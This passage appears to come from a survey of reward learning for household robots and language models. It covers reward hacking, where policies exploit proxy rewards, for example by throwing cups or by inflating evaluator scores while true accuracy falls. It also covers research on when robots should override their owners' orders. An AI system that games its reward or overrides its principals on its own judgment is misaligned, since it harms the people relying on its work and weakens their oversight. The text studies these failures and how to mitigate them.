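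Eisenstein and colleagues found several such failures. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and assistants overused certain answer formats. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems with several evaluators instead of one. The model's reward rose more smoothly, but late in training its true accuracy fell while the evaluators' scores kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator.

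The drawer experiments suggest that robots have the same problem. Robometer and RoboReward-8B were trained on different sets of recordings, yet both scored the wrong drawer higher when the instruction named the top one. Subtracting their disagreement from the reward would therefore probably not have made a robot more cautious.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the penalty altogether by spreading a policy's behavior over several plausible rewards. This method coped with unreliable judges of mathematics answers better than penalized ensembles did. It works well when someone can pick the best of several answers, but a robot whose teacher is absent acts without anyone making that choice. If it handles half the wine glasses in a way that only some of its reward models approve of, it may break them.

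### Treating the reward as evidence

An ensemble gives a rough idea of which rewards fit the owner's feedback. A Bayesian robot represents this more directly, by giving every candidate reward function $R$ a probability and updating it as feedback arrives:

$$P(R \mid \text{feedback}) \propto P(\text{feedback} \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Suppose the robot initially thinks its owner is equally likely to want a firm grip on everything or only on sturdy things. Fifty approvals for gripping mugs firmly fit both possibilities equally well, so the robot still gives each a probability of one half. A single reward model trained on the same approvals might have learned to favor a firm grip on everything, with no indication of uncertainty.

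The robot then has to act on this belief. Suppose a firm grip on a wine glass is worth 3 if the first possibility is true and −1 if the second is, while a light grip is worth 0.8 either way. The firm grip has the higher average, 1.0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will use it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that maximizing expected reward is the same as planning with a single averaged reward, so the robot's uncertainty no longer affects what it does. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward would use the light grip.

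If the probabilities are right, averaging gives the best results in the long run. Extra caution may still be justified, because the probabilities may be wrong or the owner may care more about avoiding a disaster than about the average result.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this approach to rewards that engineers write by hand. In their example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward says nothing reliable about it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in. Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants in the places she had in mind. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward $\tilde{R}$ if it leads to good results there:

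$$P(\tilde{R} \mid R) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

Here $V$ is the true reward, measured by $R$, that a robot following $\tilde{R}$ would earn in Alice's training environment, and $\beta$ reflects how good she is at designing rewards. That environment had no lava, so a true reward that punishes lava explains her choice of $\tilde{R}$ as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her reward and remains uncertain about whether lava is bad.

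The robot draws a sample of rewards from its belief and, at each step, assumes the worst of them is true. In simulated landscapes where lava covered 5% of the test map but none of the training map, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. This held even when it saw terrain only as 50 measurements, with no label for lava. It did less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the familiar types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

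A dish robot could do the equivalent by recording what the owner's presses covered along with the presses themselves. If the record showed feedback only about mugs, the robot could treat its high score for gripping a wine glass as a guess. But the candidate rewards have to include the true one, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of the robot's measurements, and they warn that the method can't be expected to work if no such sum comes close to what the designer wants.

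Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot also avoids good surprises. It would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as around lava. If the designers set the value of the robot's starting position to zero under every candidate reward, a sufficiently uncertain robot stays where it is. The researchers therefore expected that asking the designer further questions would be essential. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed a version that asks the designer to choose between reward functions, and it did substantially better in new environments.

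### Planning for every reward that fits the proxy

A robot can be cautious without a list of candidate rewards if engineers know roughly how closely its proxy reward tracks the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the two have a correlation of $r$ on the starting policy's behavior. Many reward functions meet this condition, and they can differ greatly on behavior the starting policy rarely shows. The method trains the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions gives it the lowest reward.

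The researchers found an exact formula for that worst case. After rescaling the proxy so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 under the starting policy, the policy maximizes

$$r\,\bar{R} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar{R}^2}$$

$\bar{R}$ is the new policy's average proxy reward, and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behavior has moved from the starting policy's. For each behavior, the new share is squared and divided by the old share, and $\chi^2$ is the sum of these results minus 1. A lower correlation makes the penalty for moving away larger.

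Suppose the dish robot's starting policy fumbles 50% of cups, shelves 49% properly and throws 1% onto the shelf, breaking them. The reward model scores these outcomes 0, 1 and 2, but their true values are 0, 1 and 0. On the starting policy's behavior, the model's scores have a correlation of 0.92 with the true values, which looks very good.

| Policy | Rescaled proxy reward | χ² | Worst-case value |
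|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shelves properly | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Always throws | 2.87 | 99 | −1.10 |

Throwing scores higher on the proxy, but proper shelving has the higher worst-case value. Throwing is rare in the starting policy, so the correlation $r$ is weak evidence of throwing's true value. The protection against throwing depends on estimating $r$ accurately, because the method would also choose throwing if the engineers assumed a correlation above about 0.98.

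Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and tomato watering, and on a language model. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalizes distance from the starting policy. Higher numbers in the table are better.

| Task | True reward, starting policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
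|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method improved the worst case and achieved a higher true reward than the starting policy in all five tasks, but its true reward was lower than ORPO's in three of them. ORPO made the pandemic policy worse than it was before training. An ensemble of reward models, tested only on the language model, scored 16.1, barely above the starting policy.

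The method reduced how much the robot could lose but did not guarantee that training would help, because every trained policy's worst-case value is negative, while the starting policy's is 0 by definition. These figures also leave out situations the starting policy never reached, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

Training with a poor choice of $r$, the assumed correlation, can produce a worse policy than not training at all. In the tomato task, the new method's true reward was 8.2 with $r = 0.4$, but only 0.1 with $r = 0.1$ and 0.4 with $r = 0.9$. The untrained policy earned 6.0. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating $r$ from a sample of behavior whose true reward is known and using the low end of the confidence interval. For a household robot, the owner would have to supply that sample by judging the starting policy's attempts.

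### When deferring does harm

A robot that follows any of these rules can still be of little use. If it leaves every unfamiliar object alone, the owner may still have to unload a dishwasher full of wine glasses. If it asks whenever it is unsure, answering it can take as much effort as putting the dishes away. Even Active AMPS, which calls on people sparingly, interrupted them three times in a session of about 15 minutes.

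Following a person's instructions can also lead to bad outcomes, because people make mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that carries out every order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does what seems best. Suppose an owner has asked for mugs on the low shelf 30 times and today absent-mindedly says "top shelf". The obedient robot puts the mug on the top shelf, while the other may recognize the mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's assumptions are correct, acting on the average of its belief about the owner's preferences does at least as well in expectation as obeying, and strictly better unless the person always gives the best order. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn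 what the person wants.

This argument depends on the robot's assumptions being correct, and they seldom are. The same paper simulates robots whose model of the person omits some of the things the person cares about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient robot. If the dish robot's reward model can't represent which way a handle points, the robot will treat repeated requests to turn the handles left as mistakes. A robot's independent judgment is therefore least reliable when its reward model is incomplete, and the robot can't detect what is missing.

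A robot can sometimes detect that its reward model is incomplete. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders and, for each one, work out which action it would have chosen if that order were its only evidence. With a suitable estimation method, this should nearly always be the action the person ordered. If it often differs, the model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, this check improved the results of robots with incomplete models and did not hurt robots with complete ones.

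Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience. That seems right for a robot whose reward model was learned from an absent owner's button presses. The model almost certainly leaves something out, and a mug on the wrong shelf is easier to fix than a robot that has learned to overrule its owner.

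## Repairing a reward model with new human input

When the owner comes home, the robot can find out where its reward model is wrong, but the owner may have only ten minutes to help. If the owner judged a random sample of attempts, most of that time would go to cases the model already scores correctly. The robot should ask about the cases where the answer would change the model most, then update the model without losing what it learned correctly from earlier teaching.

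### Choosing what to ask

A choice between two attempts gives the robot at most one bit of information, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out. One bit is enough to halve the possibilities, but many questions give far less. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, have the robot pick the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - E_R\left[H(\text{answer} \mid R)\right]$$

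$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two attempts, it is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the owner will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the owner's reward function $R$, since people sometimes answer carelessly or can't see a difference between the attempts.

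Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want cup handles pointing left or right. The table shows three pairs of attempts the robot could ask about.

| Pair | Chance of choosing the first if the owner likes left | Chance if the owner likes right | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the shelf, cup on the floor | 98% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
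| Handle left, handle right | 95% | 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Two placements a millimeter apart | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot can already predict the first answer. It can't predict the second because it lacks data, so it would learn the most from asking that question. The third is just as hard to predict, but only because the owner can't tell the placements apart.

An older method, volume removal, picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. It scores the last two pairs equally, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this measure, showing the same attempt twice is one of the best possible questions. They compared the methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base. Each person answered 15 questions from each method. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulated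 tasks, they also preferred the behavior learned from those questions. The researchers did not compare the learned behavior on the Fetch robot.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) also used 15 questions per method, with ten people. Christiano and colleagues needed 700 answers for their simulated robots. But their neural networks had much more to learn, whereas Bıyık and colleagues assumed the reward was a weighted sum of a few measurements chosen in advance.

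They also prove that a robot should stop asking when no question's expected information justifies the burden of asking it. In the example, one choice of the left-pointing handle makes the robot 95% sure of the preference. Asking again would bring only 0.17 bits, so a robot that requires at least 0.2 bits per answer would stop. This rule assumes preferences stay the same. As with Active AMPS, a robot that follows it may never ask about handles again, unless its certainty fades over time.

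### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A robot can also use earlier demonstrations to decide what to ask. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with demonstrations in which a person attended to some features of a task and neglected others. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. A statistical test identifies the neglected features, and a language model identifies irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple.

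The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it asks about those.

In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method outperformed keeping all the old evidence by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one setup. When the test wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot started out worse because it had discarded what it had learned about that feature.

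Twelve people then answered ten questions about each of two tasks, under four conditions. Discarding the unreliable evidence improved the learned reward, as did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about, and doing both worked best. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether it could find them.

Asking too many questions that direct people's attention can also reduce performance. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few of these questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the neglected feature.

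Merker and colleagues showed people simulated videos because, with a real robot, they would have had to make it behave badly to get feedback on bad behavior. They warn that reward models trained on feedback about only safe attempts overrate behavior people reject.

### Adding a correction to the old reward

Learning a new reward from scratch would waste whatever the old one got right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the old reward and learn only a correction to it. Their method is called Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the repaired reward is

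$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{old}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ is a neural network, and the first round uses a correction of 0. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record attempts by this policy and by a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask a person to compare pairs of attempts, one from each policy.
4. Refit $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

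Training steers the first policy, but not the reference policy, toward whatever the reward overrates, so comparing the two tends to expose the overrated steps. PBRR then fits the correction by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{right}}\left[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\left[g(\text{preferred})^2\right]$$

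$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss for the repaired reward, and $g(A)$ is the total correction over attempt A. The second term applies to pairs that the old reward ranked correctly and discourages changes to either attempt's reward. The third applies to pairs it ranked wrongly and discourages changes to the preferred attempt's reward, so most of the correction is made to the rejected attempt's reward. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as evidence accumulates, so the comparisons can outweigh both penalties.

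Suppose a reward model gives 2 to throwing a cup onto the shelf and 1 to placing it there, but the owner prefers the placed cup. Raising placement to 3 or lowering throwing to 0 would correct the ranking equally well, but the third term favors lowering throwing. This matters because the preferred attempt may still be bad. If the reference policy places cups clumsily, raising the score for placement would teach the robot to be clumsy. The ordinary loss had a similar effect in a simulated tomato-watering task, where the agent copied a reference policy that watered only a few of the tomatoes.

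### How well the correction works

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on tomato watering, traffic control, blood glucose control and pandemic policy. A program supplied 361 comparisons per round for the first two tasks, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. After two rounds, PBRR beat every other method in three tasks and matched the best one in traffic control. By the end, it had matched or beaten every other method, including those that learned a reward from scratch, in all four tasks. The results are averages of three runs.

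A round of 361 comparisons involves only 38 attempts, 19 from each policy, so an owner could settle every comparison by ranking those attempts. At a minute per attempt, watching them would still take more than half an hour per round.

A random reference policy worked about as well as one based on demonstrations, though few owners would want a robot to move at random near fragile objects. The repaired rewards also trained new policies successfully in the three tasks where the researchers tried this. In the glucose task, however, performance eventually fell when training continued much longer than it had during the repair, so a repair may fix only the errors that the policy reaches during the repair itself.

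The researchers also prove that total regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{T}$ for a variant of PBRR that sometimes compares other policies when those would be more informative. With 100 times as many rounds, the limit on average regret per round falls to about a tenth. The proof assumes that an attempt's return is a weighted sum of known features. The version they tested is instead guaranteed to end up with a policy at least as good as the reference policy, given unlimited, error-free comparisons based on regret.

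PBRR started from handwritten rewards in all these tests. It could also start from a frozen reward model learned from button presses, and it is well suited to correcting behavior that such a model overrates. But the second term relies on the old reward wherever that reward ranks a pair correctly, and a learned model can rank a pair correctly for the wrong reason, as Robometer did with successes and fumbles in the drawer task.

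If the owner's wishes have changed, the old model may also underrate what the owner now wants. PBRR can cope with this. When the starting tomato reward wrongly penalized watering some of the tomatoes, the method still came close to the best possible result but needed more comparisons.

The closest evidence for robots comes from Cao and colleagues, who also learned an additive correction and got good results on manipulation tasks. Their method compares only the current policy's attempts, and it did poorly in the tomato task because the policy never explored most of the tomatoes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it worked for robots because the starting reward already led them toward the goal. If the fault is a wrong-object failure and a simulator is available, re-rendering the scene may repair the scores without new labels.

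### Teaching a missing concept

A correction can't help if the reward model can't represent what the owner cares about. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop until a person pushes the arm aside. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as height above the table, but those features don't include distance from the laptop.

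The robot assumes that people choose corrections with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the reward of the corrected path. It estimates $\beta$ along with the feature weights. If some combination of known features makes the correction look like an improvement, the estimate of $\beta$ is high and the robot adjusts the weights of those features. Otherwise, the estimate is low and the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

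The person does this with feature traces. To teach distance from the laptop, they place the gripper directly above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable. The robot assumes that the feature weakens steadily along the path, so any two positions form a comparison. The traces averaged 39 positions, and a path of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then uses the original push to decide how much the feature matters.

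An expert used a real robot arm to teach the missing feature in three tasks. Whatever the amount of data, the learned reward was closer to the true one than a reward a neural network learned from full demonstrations. Twelve other people then used a simulated arm to teach three features, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. But these participants all had technical backgrounds and had been told what to teach, and Bobu and colleagues note that a concept such as comfort might be hard to demonstrate.

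*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no known features. The extended method still usually beat learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

Detecting a missing concept this way depends on the reward model having only a few features. A large neural network could probably explain almost any push by some feature, such as the color of the tablecloth, and the robot would then not ask for new input.

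### Combining demonstrations, pushes and comparisons

An owner with ten minutes may want to show the robot one thing, push its arm during another and choose between two attempts at a third. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, turn all three into comparisons and add up their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{demonstrations}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{corrections}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preferences}}$$

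In Mehta and Losey's method, a demonstration should score higher than slightly distorted copies of itself. A corrected stretch of movement should score higher than both its distorted copies and what the robot was doing before the person pushed it. The robot retrains three neural networks after every input and uses their average score. By default, demonstrations come first and comparisons last. Mehta and Losey cite a proof from the work behind *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) that such an order is best.

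Fifteen people taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks. They gave the new method two inputs of each kind, six in total, and the rival methods also got six. The new method learned better movements than all three rivals in one task and than two of them in the other two tasks. Teaching and learning together took about ten minutes.

In a separate test with simulated teachers, Mehta and Losey compared their method with Feature Expansive Reward Learning. When the robot had all the relevant features, their method did about as well or worse. When one or more features were missing, it did better after 20 inputs, even though the other method also received ten feature traces for each missing feature. Corrections may therefore teach a missing concept well enough without feature traces, at least when the teacher is as consistent as a simulated one.

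### Refreshing the model during training

If the owner is home every evening, the robot can keep updating its reward model as its behavior changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses much the same loop as Christiano and colleagues used, but for language models. For each of 64 prompts, the current policy writes 16 responses, and a simulated person chooses between two randomly picked responses. Updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, gave worse results.

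*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) similarly refits its reward model to simulated ratings or comparisons of an agent's recent behavior. It notes that a person must judge two attempts to make a comparison but only one to give a rating, which matters when time is short.

Many robot reward models, including those of Wu and colleagues, stay frozen throughout policy training. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead updates its reward model alongside the policy and reports better policy learning in simulation and on real robots. But the reward model learns from whether each attempt succeeded, not from human judgments. Such updates can adapt it to new robot behavior, but not to a change in what the owner wants.

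*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates a language reward model without any new labels. Its method, R2M, also gives the reward model numbers that the policy computes internally while generating a response. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model to score the first above the second. This training changes only a small part of the network, so each update takes little compute.

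R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of an eight-billion-parameter policy on a chat benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. In a summarization task, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. But when the researchers updated only the reward model's final scoring layer, using its original scores and no information from inside the policy, the summarization win rate fell to 66.9%. A reward model that learns from its own rankings can reinforce its mistakes. If a robot's reward model already ranked the wrong drawer highest, it could become more confident in that error, so R2M can't replace asking the owner.

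### Weighing old judgments against new ones

A reward model that trains only on the latest answers may lose what it learned from earlier ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this by refitting the correction to every comparison collected so far, and Mehta and Losey also keep earlier inputs when they retrain. But keeping old inputs this way gives outdated judgments as much weight as current ones.

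Suppose the owner chose the left-pointing handle in 190 of 200 old comparisons and the right-pointing handle in 19 of 20 new ones. A model fitted to all 220 will still give the left-pointing handle an 87% chance of being chosen. The prediction reverses only if each new answer counts more than ten times as much as an old one.

Giving every judgment less weight as it ages would solve this problem but could create another. If the robot hasn't broken a cup for a year, all the owner's complaints about breakage are old, so newer judgments about speed or neatness would override them more easily.

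It seems better to decide topic by topic which old judgments to keep. The method of Merker and colleagues does this for poorly taught features, and it could also work for changed preferences. If the owner reverses several old choices about handles but none about breakage, the robot could discard what it learned about handles, keep the rest and ask a few new questions. This requires a reward model whose parts can change separately. In a large neural network, new answers about handles may also change the scores for grip or speed, so old judgments on those topics should stay in the training data.

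### When a different person comes home

New answers may also come from someone other than the owner. If the owner always chooses left-pointing handles and a partner always chooses right-pointing ones, a model trained on equal numbers of their answers will rate the two directions as equally good, just as it would two placements a millimeter apart. A robot that chooses questions by information gain would then stop asking about handles, even though both people care which way they point.

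The robot should therefore record who gave each judgment. A design like PBRR could add a correction for each person to a shared reward, so a new teacher wouldn't have to explain that broken cups are bad. Numerical ratings would also need calibration for each person, as in the work of Yu and colleagues.

Bobu and colleagues provide some evidence that one person can build on another's teaching. They combined features taught by the 12 participants with an expert's corrections, which set how much each feature mattered. The resulting rewards were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations alone. But everyone was teaching toward the same true reward, so the test doesn't show what a robot should do when its teachers disagree.
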